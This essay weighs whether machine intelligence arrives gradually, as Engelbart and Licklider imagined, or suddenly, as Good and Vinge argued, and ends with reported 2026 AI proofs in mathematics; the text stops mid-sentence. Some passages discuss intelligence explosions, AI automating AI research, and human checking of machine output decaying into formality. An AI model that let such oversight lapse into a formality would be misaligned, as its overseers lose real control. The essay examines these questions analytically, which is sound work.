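# Does machine intelligence arrive gradually, as an extension of print, broadcasting and computing?

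## The claim that machine intelligence has been arriving for centuries

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the US Air Force on how computers might help people think, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote that "the development of 'artificial intelligence' has been going on for centuries". The term "artificial intelligence" was then seven years old and usually meant programs that would reason by themselves, but Engelbart used it more broadly. People think with words, diagrams, lists and methods of work that earlier generations made, which let them solve problems that nobody could solve otherwise. If solving harder problems is a mark of intelligence, then each of these inventions added some intelligence, and that addition was artificial. On this account, the computer is the latest of these inventions.

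On the gradual-extension view, machine intelligence grows step by step out of tools that extend human thinking, from writing and print to broadcasting and computers. The changes can still be large, and even fast. Engelbart thought that people could gain as much in mental effectiveness as they had gained in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats, and that planned research could bring the gains much faster than the market would. But a person stays in charge of the work throughout. Holders of the rival sudden-arrival view expect AI to go from below human ability to far above it in a short time by the standards of earlier technologies.

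In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument also depends on a short step from a machine as good as a person to one far better. Good thought the step was short because if engineers could build the first machine at all, they could probably build the second for about double the cost, but he did not derive that figure from anything. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

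In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and "our models must be discarded". The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching singularity in human affairs, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the Singularity. He expected the change to come faster than any previous technical revolution, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

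### Three questions in one dispute

Engelbart and Good agree more than their conclusions suggest. Good expected that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines working very closely together, and that their successes by about 1980 would attract the money for the next step. Engelbart's picture is roughly the same, but Good treats this partnership as the stage before an intelligence explosion. The dispute is easier to judge in three parts, because a person can answer each part differently.

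Engelbart's claim requires that earlier technologies made people more capable. Whether they did is a causal question, which depends on whether people with print, radio or computers did better than similar people without them, at which tasks, and whether they kept any of the gain when they didn't have the tool. The answer could be yes for writing and no for television. Neither answer would show how fast the next technology will arrive.

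The evidence on whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps is the record of particular quantities over time, such as the price of a book or a program's score on a test. Good's argument requires fast progress after a certain point, but not jumps before it. A smooth past therefore counts against the argument only if the same forces continue to govern progress after that point.

Some writers list great breakthroughs, from farming through print to the computer, observe that the gaps between them get shorter, and predict a date by extending the series to the year in which the gaps vanish. One can accept that history has sped up and still reject that date. Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it does not depend on any such list.

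The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, similarly divided the subject, finding acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of a singularity. He gives the physicist Eric Chaisson as an example of someone who accepts only two of these. Chaisson agrees that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but denies that its arrival would be more important than earlier steps in the growth of complex systems.

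A tool augments a person if it raises what they can do while they still direct the work, and a machine automates work if it both does the work and directs it. Good mentions a colleague's 1946 suggestion that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper", which is augmentation, whereas a machine that designs its own successor is automation. Which term applies depends on the size of the task, since a calculator automates long division and thereby augments an accountant. A history full of small automations therefore fits Engelbart's account. The sudden-arrival view concerns the automation of whole jobs, above all the job of AI research.

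### Jumps, rates and curves

A discontinuity is a jump above a past trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures its size as the number of years of progress at the old rate that arrived at once. In an example from the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

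A change of rate is a lasting change in how fast a quantity grows, and it can happen without any jump in the level. For quantities that grow by multiplying, the rate is easiest to state as the time they take to double, called the doubling time. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same.

A hypothetical quantity starts at 100 and doubles every ten years. In one case, it jumps to four times its level just after year 20, then continues to double every ten years. In another case, it doesn't jump, but starts doubling every five years from that point.

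| Year | Steady exponential growth | Jump in level | Change of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 30 | 800 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 50 | 3,200 | 12,800 | 25,600 |

The leap equals two doublings, or twenty years of progress at the old rate, and in year 30 it looks much more dramatic than the change in growth rate. By year 40 the quantity whose growth rate changed has caught up with the one that leapt. By year 50 it is twice as large, and the gap keeps growing. Someone who knew only the figures for years 20 and 40 could not tell which change had happened.

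Sparse records make this worse. If the rate of progress doubles, yearly readings each show two years' progress at the old rate, which would not look like a jump. With a reading every ten years, the first one after the change shows twenty years' progress, an apparent discontinuity of ten years and enough to reach AI Impacts' lower threshold. Often only widely spaced readings survive from the early history of technology.

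Progress can be fast without discontinuities. A quantity that doubles steadily every four months has none, yet it grows more than thirty-thousandfold in five years. A finding that AI has followed its trend is therefore evidence against jumps, but it doesn't establish how steep the trend is.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so no date on the curve is special. The point where the curve seems to turn sharply upward depends on the scale of the graph. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, the next 10, then 5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 80 years, and the formula becomes infinite in year 80. No real quantity can become infinite, so anything growing this way has to depart from the formula before that date.

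A growth curve can have a singularity in this mathematical sense, which is easy to confuse with Vinge's. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word for a place where some regularity fails, and that nothing has to become infinite there.

An exponential trend can still yield a date if one adds a threshold from another source. Vinge's reasoning was roughly of this kind, with the power of the human brain as the threshold, but that power is hard to estimate. He reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that the shortfall might be as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months (a round figure, for illustration), the smaller gap closes in about 15 years and the larger in about 50. The same trend therefore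 gives dates about 35 years apart, depending on the estimate of the brain's power. Vinge conceded that if the larger figure was right, the Singularity might never come, because hardware progress could stall first.

### The arrival of an ability and its spread

A machine may be able to do something long before many people use it for that purpose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who defend a modern form of the gradual view called "AI as normal technology", distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

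A program's abilities can improve gradually while its use spreads suddenly, or the reverse. A translation program might improve a little every year for twenty years before a phone maker puts it on a billion handsets in one update. Or a laboratory might find, within a month, a way to make a program draft contracts better than any lawyer, but courts and insurers might take fifteen years to accept the results. Whether the change seemed sudden would then depend on whether someone was watching the laboratory or the law firms.

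Engelbart's remarks about slowness are mostly about how technology spreads. He wrote that new office equipment normally enters the market slowly, and that people change how they work a little at a time before they want anything more radical. Good's argument is almost entirely about what machines can do. To that extent both could be right, though a machine able to design its successors might do so before it had many customers.

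Tests of the dispute that use economic growth mix AI's ability with how widely it is used. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who predicted that before AI becomes incredibly powerful there will be AI that is merely very powerful, enough to produce economic growth of, say, 50% though not 100%, and that the gap will probably be years. One could check this prediction, but growth of 50% requires wide use as well as great ability. If businesses adopt AI slowly, this earlier growth may never show in the figures, and we could infer little from its absence about whether the ability came in a jump.

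### What would count for or against each view

Some findings would not settle the question. Proof that print made people more capable would support Engelbart's description of the past, but Good could accept it without changing his argument. A smooth record of AI progress would also do little to settle it, because prominent believers in a fast transition predict one. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay by writers from both camps, those who expect superintelligence within a decade say that progress will be continuous and will accelerate rapidly around the time AI systems automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual improvement from year to year, so the camps disagree about whether the rate of progress will change.

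The best test would therefore be to compare the doubling time of AI abilities before and after AI systems take over AI research. If it shortens sharply and keeps shortening, that favours sudden arrival. If it stays the same once AI systems do most of the research, the main step in Good's argument fails. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, estimates that such a self-improving loop will start in two to ten years.

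The gradual-extension view also implies a long period in which people working with machines do better than machines working alone, over most kinds of mental work and with the person contributing more than formal approval. If that period lasts only a few years, that would count against the view, because the tools will have stopped being extensions of people, however smoothly their abilities rose. How short the period would have to be is a matter of judgement. Vinge distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which the whole transition takes years, from a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours, and even a soft takeoff could be sudden compared with the centuries over which writing and print spread.

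In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge also described what we might see if the sudden-arrival view were wrong. Large software projects would collapse in ever more spectacular ways, buyers would lose interest in faster hardware that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down even though they had not reached any physical limit. According to a participant in the online discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment, toward the sudden-arrival view, if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could disagree about which products count as "fairly general-purpose".

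Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and none was. Vinge's predicted window, which Vinge (2010) reaffirmed, runs until 2030. Missed dates are weaker evidence against the argument about self-improvement than they seem, because a wrong guess about costs or brains can make a date wrong even if the argument is sound. Still, each failure should lower one's confidence in the method that produced the date, and anyone who moves the date after every failure should say what observation would make them give up the view.

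## Tools as parts of a thinking system

Engelbart's remark about centuries of artificial intelligence came out of a theory of how people solve problems too large for an unaided mind. Someone with ordinary senses, muscles and brain who grew up without cars, libraries or committees could not drive through traffic, request a book or call a meeting. Engelbart argued that such a person lacks the aids that a culture builds up over generations, which he sorted into four classes. Artifacts are physical objects, including those people use to handle symbols, such as pencils. Language is the concepts people use to divide up the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Methodology is the procedures and strategies people use to organize their work, and training is the practice that makes them good enough at using the other three. He called the combination of a person and these aids the H-LAM/T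 system, for human, language, artifacts, methodology and training.

People learn and act in small steps, and a complex problem needs a large one. Aids to thought help by breaking the large step into small ones. Engelbart called any piece of thought or action a "process", made up of smaller processes. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up a letter, and letters make up a memo. Writing the memo may be one step in organizing a committee, which may be one step in changing a policy. Each person has a repertoire of low-level processes and uses the same ones in many higher-level processes.

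He divided processes into three kinds. An explicit-human process happens entirely inside a person, such as composing a sentence in one's head. An explicit-artifact process runs in a machine without human intervention, such as the movements inside a typewriter that put ink on the page. A composite process contains both. A writer can plan and compose a short memo mentally, so that only copying and distributing it are composite. For a long memo, even the planning is composite, because the writer works it out on paper.

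Something also has to decide which process comes next. Engelbart called this the executive process, which consists of planning, selecting and supervising. He thought people did it with a mixture of habit, strategy, prejudice and intuition. When a telephone rings, the executive part is realizing what the ringing means and starting the direct work in the right order, first picking up the receiver and then saying hello.

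Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, compared the way a person organizes work to a network of contractors. Each contractor plans a job, writes the specifications, hires subcontractors and supervises them, and only those at the bottom do any production work. A person has to do the planning for every contractor with one mind, a little at a time, which leaves less attention for the work itself. If the workers knew what to do and when, nobody would notice that the contractors were gone. Engelbart therefore expected significant gains even from a computer that only made executive processes, such as planning and supervising, more effective.

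### One cheap change

Engelbart illustrated how an improvement spreads through such a hierarchy by imagining a new writing machine whose only innovation is that it lets the writer copy text without retyping it. The machine is a fast electric typewriter that adds an invisible code to each character it prints. When the writer passes a pencil-shaped reader over a line of old text, the machine types the line again.

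The immediate effect is on drafting. A writer can put down thoughts in any order, then assemble a second draft from pieces of the first. Because reordering now takes little effort, the writer can follow more complicated trains of thought without getting lost. The writer can also keep special files that feed into current work and take material from it, which was too much trouble before. These files allow still more complex procedures. By then the change extends well beyond typing to higher-level procedures. Changes can also spread downward, when a new high-level procedure uses a low-level skill that the person always had but never needed. Engelbart thought a writer would need a long time to exhaust the possibilities, and that human aids to thinking had been evolving in this way since the first human brain.

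The machine closely resembles later word processors, so the example holds up as a description of a tool. The example is ambiguous as an argument about speed. It could support gradualism, since people work out the consequences one at a time. But it also shows one inexpensive device reorganizing a large part of someone's working life, as one would expect in a rapid change.

Engelbart also tried the opposite, making a tool worse. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. A seven-word sentence took 7 seconds to type, 20 seconds to write by hand normally, and 65 seconds to write with the brick. Writing larger cut the time to 42 seconds, but the sentence then needed a separate sheet of paper, and writing it twice tired an untrained arm.

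Engelbart argued that if the easiest pencil to use had always been as awkward as one tied to a brick, commerce and government would have kept different records, and fewer people would have attempted long calculations or careful written arguments. Writing systems would probably have evolved to need less movement. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) quotes his later explanation that it is "only a matter of happenstance" that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do.

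The timings show that a clumsy tool slows handwriting by a factor of a little over three. The rest is conjecture, and Engelbart claimed only a little intuitive support for his hypothesis that the means of handling symbols shape language and thought. A gain in speed at one level may also produce a smaller gain at the levels above it. Nobody supposes that people with typewriters think three times as well, although typing was almost three times as fast as handwriting in the same trial.

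### Where the intelligence is

At first Engelbart rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he traced to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, because he was not trying to make anyone cleverer. He accepted it after asking where the intelligence is in a computer doing a complicated job. The job consists of statements in a programming language, which break down into basic machine commands. Storage units and adders carry out those commands, and they are made of simple circuits, which are made of particles. No part at any level is intelligent by itself. Engelbart concluded that the intelligence lies in how the parts are organized, and he thought the same was true of a brain and its nerve cells.

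The same reasoning applies to a person with pencil and paper. Most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but they can do it on paper with the method taught in school. Paper cannot multiply by itself, so the ability exists only in the combination. On Engelbart's account, using the tools neither changes the person's native intelligence nor makes the tools intelligent. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, and the language, artifacts, methodology and training are the amplifier.

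*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses the computer game Tetris to answer the possible objection that a person does the thinking and merely uses the paper. In Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and not only to position it after deciding where it should go. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argued that we shouldn't treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

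Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument from processes to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga remembers the address and goes there too. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They considered the case clear because Otto consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically accepts what he finds. He had also endorsed each entry earlier, though they were less sure that this was necessary.

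Otto might lose the notebook, but Inga's memory also fails when she is drunk, and a surgeon could tamper with it. A critic may still prefer to say that Otto knows only where to look. Clark and Chalmers replied that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, though they conceded that they were partly recommending how people ought to use the word "belief". Who is right matters little for the dispute about AI, because Otto reaches the museum either way. Clark and Chalmers also observed that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. This observation is more useful here because it gives a practical way to test whether a component matters. The brick demonstration was a mild version of that test.

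### How long the partnership lasts

Not all writers in the 1960s who described tools as extensions of people thought that people stayed in charge. In *Understanding Media*, the Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan (1964) treated every medium as an extension of some human faculty: the wheel extends the foot, clothing extends the skin, and electric media extend the nervous system. He also thought that each extension numbs the faculty it extends, and that people help machines reproduce as bees help plants. He expected the series of extensions to end in a technological simulation of consciousness. McLuhan argued by analogy and offered no way to measure how far a medium extends anyone, so his book is weak evidence about capability. It does show that someone can believe in a continuous development from the wheel to thinking machines without believing that people direct it.

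The American psychologist Licklider also started from insects in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). A certain fig tree depends on one species of insect for pollination, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the fig. He wanted a similarly close partnership between people and computers, unlike the older arrangement in which a machine merely extends an arm or an eye. His evidence that it would help came from a study of only himself. In 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours making six experiments comparable, then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

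Licklider's diary makes a plausible case that a machine could take over the tasks that filled most of his hours without taking over the judgement, though he acknowledged that one psychologist's record can't give a reliable percentage for anyone else. In his plan, people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers would calculate, plot, search and simulate.

But Licklider did not expect this division to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions people then considered their own, and he conceded the distant future to them. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The partnership outlasted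 the fifteen years by decades. His uncertainty is more instructive than the estimate, because he understood the partnership well enough to help design it and still could not say, within a factor of fifty, how long it would last.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described improving people with computers as a second route to the Singularity. He called this intelligence amplification and observed that it was already happening, mostly unrecognized. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He thought this route might well be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. One of the projects he proposed was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

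If Vinge was right, tools that extend people could lead to superhuman intelligence quickly, with a person inside the system the whole time. People who hold the gradual-extension view usually assume that such tools bring change slowly. Engelbart also expected improvements in his system to feed one another, though this never led to runaway progress at his own laboratory.

### Who directs the work

Engelbart's theory establishes that intelligence can be spread over people and tools. The gradual-extension view also requires that the machine's share grow slowly and that the executive process stay with the person, and the theory shows neither. Engelbart assumed that the human makes the key decision that solves a problem, and his H-LAM/T system includes a human by definition. A machine that worked without a person would therefore fall outside the theory rather than contradict it.

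His three kinds of process are still the clearest way to describe what would change. The table applies them to his example of writing a memo. The columns for the short and long memos follow his account, with a written checklist as the tool for directing the long one. The last column is hypothetical.

| Part of the job | Short memo | Long memo | System that receives only a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
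| Planning | Explicit-human | Composite | Explicit-artifact |
| Developing the subject | Explicit-human | Composite | Explicit-artifact |
| Composing the text | Explicit-human | Composite | Explicit-artifact |
| Producing copies | Composite | Composite | Explicit-artifact |
| Distributing them | Composite | Composite | Explicit-artifact |
| Directing the steps | Explicit-human | Composite | Explicit-artifact |

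The last column contains no new kind of process. Machines ran explicit-artifact processes long before 1962, and a computer program already directs itself in a limited way when it branches on a result. Licklider described the limit: the programmer had to foresee every alternative, and if an unforeseen one came up, the whole process stopped until a person intervened. The executive process passes to the machine when the machine can handle alternatives that nobody listed in advance. The last row of the table then changes, and a composite job becomes entirely explicit-artifact.

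That last step can have a much larger effect than the steps before it. Suppose a job has ten parts, each of which takes a person an hour and a machine a minute, and the tenth part is directing the work. Machines take over the job one equal part at a time, leaving the directing until last. When they take over the ninth part, the total time falls from 128 minutes to 69, which makes the job almost twice as fast. When they take over the directing, it falls from 69 minutes to 10, which makes the job about seven times as fast. These numbers are invented, and directing may be so much harder than the other parts that machines take decades longer to manage it. Engelbart's theory is compatible with such a delay but doesn't require one.

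*Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological parts, and that we should judge the threats and promises of AI with that in mind. This seems right as history. But notebooks, slide rules and libraries do nothing until someone uses them, so our long record of absorbing such tools is only modest evidence about systems that can choose their own next step. The same uncertainty applies to whether a language model belongs with print and libraries as a cultural technology, one that passes on and reorganizes what other people know.

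Clark put the person at the core of extended thinking, but described the organism only as "currently the most active element" of the system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (Smart, 2017) quotes this passage and questions whether the core has to be an organism at all. It proposes "human-extended machine cognition" as a further possibility. Licklider had seen something similar in the large military and industrial systems of the 1950s, which he called semi-automatic because their designers had intended full automation and fallen short. Some of the operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there more to help the machine than to get help from it, although an observer might have taken them for people with powerful tools.

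### Setting goals and checking results

Defenders of the gradual-extension view can reply that people will still set the goals and check the results. This is a serious reply, because directing work has never required doing all of it. A shop owner who hires a manager still runs the business in some sense. Engelbart listed policy maker, goal setter, supervisor and proprietor, "or at least a major stockholder", among a person's roles in the system. Licklider likewise expected people to define the criteria for success and judge the machine's contributions.

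The more specific a goal is, the more direction it gives. "Tell the staff that the office closes at four on Friday" settles nearly everything about a memo, but "Make the company more profitable" leaves almost every decision to whoever carries it out, including which smaller goals to pursue. The contractor picture has an executive at every level, so a person can keep the top position while machines fill all the others. Engelbart wanted computers to serve the executive work "at all the higher levels". He meant they would help a person to direct, for example by keeping track of plans, but his theory sets no point at which this help becomes directing. When Licklider wrote that people would set the goals, he added "at least in the early years".

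Checking works well where an answer is much easier to verify than to find. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them, however hard the factors were to find. A business strategy is harder to check, because the surest test is to carry it out and wait. If checking properly takes as long as doing the work, a person under pressure will check less, and approval may become a formality without anyone intending it.

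The extended-mind argument is hard to use in support of the reply. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts its contents automatically, and under the later version of the conditions that Smart reports, the user should not usually scrutinize the information critically. A person who carefully checks a machine's output keeps control of it, but treats it more like a colleague's advice than like their own memory. If they stop checking, the machine comes closer to being part of their mind, but they give up the supervision that was supposed to keep them in charge. Otto largely avoids this problem because he wrote the entries himself, whereas someone who relies on a system that produces new conclusions did not write those conclusions.

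Clark and Chalmers's removal test, applied to the person, is a better guide to who holds the executive process than job titles are, since a person can go on signing documents long after the signature has stopped affecting them. The test would have the machine do the same tasks with and without its human supervisor and compare the results. If the work gets much worse without the supervisor, the system is still a person with tools. If it stays as good, the supervisor was contributing little to its quality, although there may be other reasons to keep one, such as legal responsibility. The trial would have to be long. Licklider expected people to handle the very improbable situations, which are individually rare but too numerous to neglect, and a short trial would include hardly any of them.

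## Language models as a successor to print

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may be the latest in the series of inventions, from writing to the internet, that let people use what others know. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) takes this view and calls the usual talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". If this view is right, language models belong in Engelbart's series of tools, and any sudden arrival of machine intelligence would have to come from some other kind of machine.

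### Prices, statistics and chatbots

The argument starts from the fact that people learn from one another's experience. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) explicitly defines "cultural technology", which the joint paper defines only implicitly. Every technology is cultural in the sense that people pass it on, but a cultural technology in Shalizi's sense changes how people pass things on, as writing, printing and sound recording did. For example, a printed manual on axe-making changes how one generation of smiths teaches the next to make an axe.

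A social technology coordinates people who mostly don't know each other. The main examples are markets, bureaucracies and elections, which all work by summarizing information. A baker who sees the price of flour rise buys less of it, without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a rail strike. The price is a lossy summary, because it leaves out most of the detail and nobody can recover the causes from it. Election results and national income figures are lossy in the same way.

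Summaries can leave out very important information. Farrell and colleagues blame the 2008 financial crisis partly on central banks that watched a few key variables while instability built up in the housing market. In a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Farrell and Shalizi give an older example from the Chicago grain trade. Standard grades let people buy grain without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor batches to get them a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain.

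The next premise is that a large model is also a lossy summary. Shalizi describes a language model as a set of probabilities for sequences of words. Its makers adjust its parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. A prompt fixes the beginning of a sequence, and the model draws a continuation from its probabilities for what comes next. Because the model treats similar contexts alike, it can respond sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in the training text, but it also ignores some distinctions.

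Farrell and colleagues conclude that a language model combines both kinds of technology: it gives people access to what others have written, as a library does, and transforms what it takes in, as a market does. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whose ratings of sample answers shaped the model.

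The last premise of Farrell and colleagues is that large models are not agents. People and other animals, they say, perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models and set new goals. Cultural technologies spread the results, but they would have nothing to spread if nobody had these abilities: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." On their account, large models only sample text and have no conception of truth and falsity, which is why they state falsehoods so fluently. They say that scaling, which gives the same designs more data and computing power, won't turn such a model into an agent. They allow that some other artificial system might become one, since human brains have these abilities.

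This last premise is the weakest, because we can't conclude what a model can never do from how its makers train it. A system that reliably predicts the last line of a long calculation has to get the calculation right, even if its makers trained it only to predict text. The examples of prices and catalogues don't support the premise, because neither can do calculations.

### What the comparison with print depends on

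The comparison between language models and print assumes that models reorganize what people already know and do not originate anything, since a printing press cannot write a book. Shalizi comes closest to stating this assumption. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who held that intelligence belongs to one person and dies with them, while intellect is what a community has stored up. The alphabet is part of intellect because millions of people who could never have invented it learn to use it. Shalizi expected large models to supply stored intellect but not creative intelligence.

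Farrell and colleagues also give a statistical reason to expect language models to do poorly on anything new. Training rewards good performance on average, and rare cases hardly affect the average. If 99 of every 100 questions are of a common type, a model that gets 95% of the common questions and 50% of the rare ones right scores 94.55% overall. A model that gets 94% of the common questions and 95% of the rare ones right scores 94.01%. Training for the best average would select the first model, although it fails on half of the rare questions.

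Shalizi qualified his view in a note, observing that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could. He had no idea what comparable feats large models might achieve, if any, and added, "Maybe we'll find out."

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the premise because nobody has written down the answers for a model to pass on. AI systems settled two of the most famous in October and November 2026.

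The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a large matrix as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller matrices, and applying his method at every level, lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. The exponent can't fall below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

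*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces the later progress on the exponent. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered it to 2.3755 in 1990, and more than three decades of refinements to their approach lowered it only to about 2.3712. Other researchers had proved that even a broad generalization of the approach, applied to the same basic object, could not get below 2.3078. OpenAI's October papers reached 2.25.

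According to Li, the advance overcomes an obstacle that Strassen met in the 1980s. Strassen had a calculation that needed few operations and consisted of two pieces that almost formed one larger matrix multiplication. The pieces share a set of variables, but one uses the variables' index as a row number and the other uses it as a column number, so he could not merge them. Merging them would have brought the exponent below 2.322. Strassen worked around the conflict with the laser method, which sacrifices part of the structure, and got 2.479. The OpenAI papers in effect show that the pieces can be merged if one uses enough copies of the calculation and accepts a loss that becomes negligible.

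Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model with producing the papers. Li calls the technique new, but Li's streamlined proof of the central step is a lopsided use of Strassen's laser method, and such lopsided arguments were already in the literature. People therefore contributed the problem, the theory that makes it precise and most of the tools.

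People also improved the result afterwards. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplified the proof and extended it from the complex numbers to every number system that allows the four arithmetic operations. OpenAI's argument had shown that fast methods exist but had not constructed one, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

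In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 2.25, which fixes the exponent exactly. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found that one intermediate step in the paper is a lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for duplicates. Researchers had sought this kind of result since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced it, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed it. The comparison with a library fits this case poorly, because a reader normally knows what they have borrowed.

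### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and independent groups confirmed it the next day.

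It is clearer who did what here than in OpenAI's case, because Alpöge described it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

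According to Alpöge's statement, which Zvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the situation where they might apply to the real problem. Claude then proposed a chain of √X transformations for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand transformations when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that this line alone would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of such moments. He also admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

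So a person chose the problem, knew which old proof to imitate and found the route. The model supplied steps that this person, one of the people best placed in the world to find them, had not found and did not at first fully understand. It proposed the length of the chain, so it did more than a piece of chalk does in a mathematician's hand. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) had made that comparison in July about Claude's part in an earlier result of Alpöge's.

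### Whether the proofs only reorganize

Farrell and colleagues can accept a good deal of this. They wrote in 2025 that models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human" and make unprecedented connections that benefit science. They also stressed that a price reflects more than any one trader knows. Their best defence seems to be that the ingredients of both proofs were scattered through the literature, and that the models combined them as a market combines scattered facts about flour.

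The view of language models as a successor to print has some support from mathematicians who have read the proofs. OpenAI had released a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis before the full one was resolved. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that this earlier proof used many things that people had toyed with but never put together. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new devices in the proofs from 38 of the 372 groups of papers that OpenAI released in October. Xie found no new foundational theory, and the proofs often applied an established method in an unfamiliar setting. But Xie classed some devices as new, including the central one in a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Xie's findings are provisional because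 an AI system made the initial readings.

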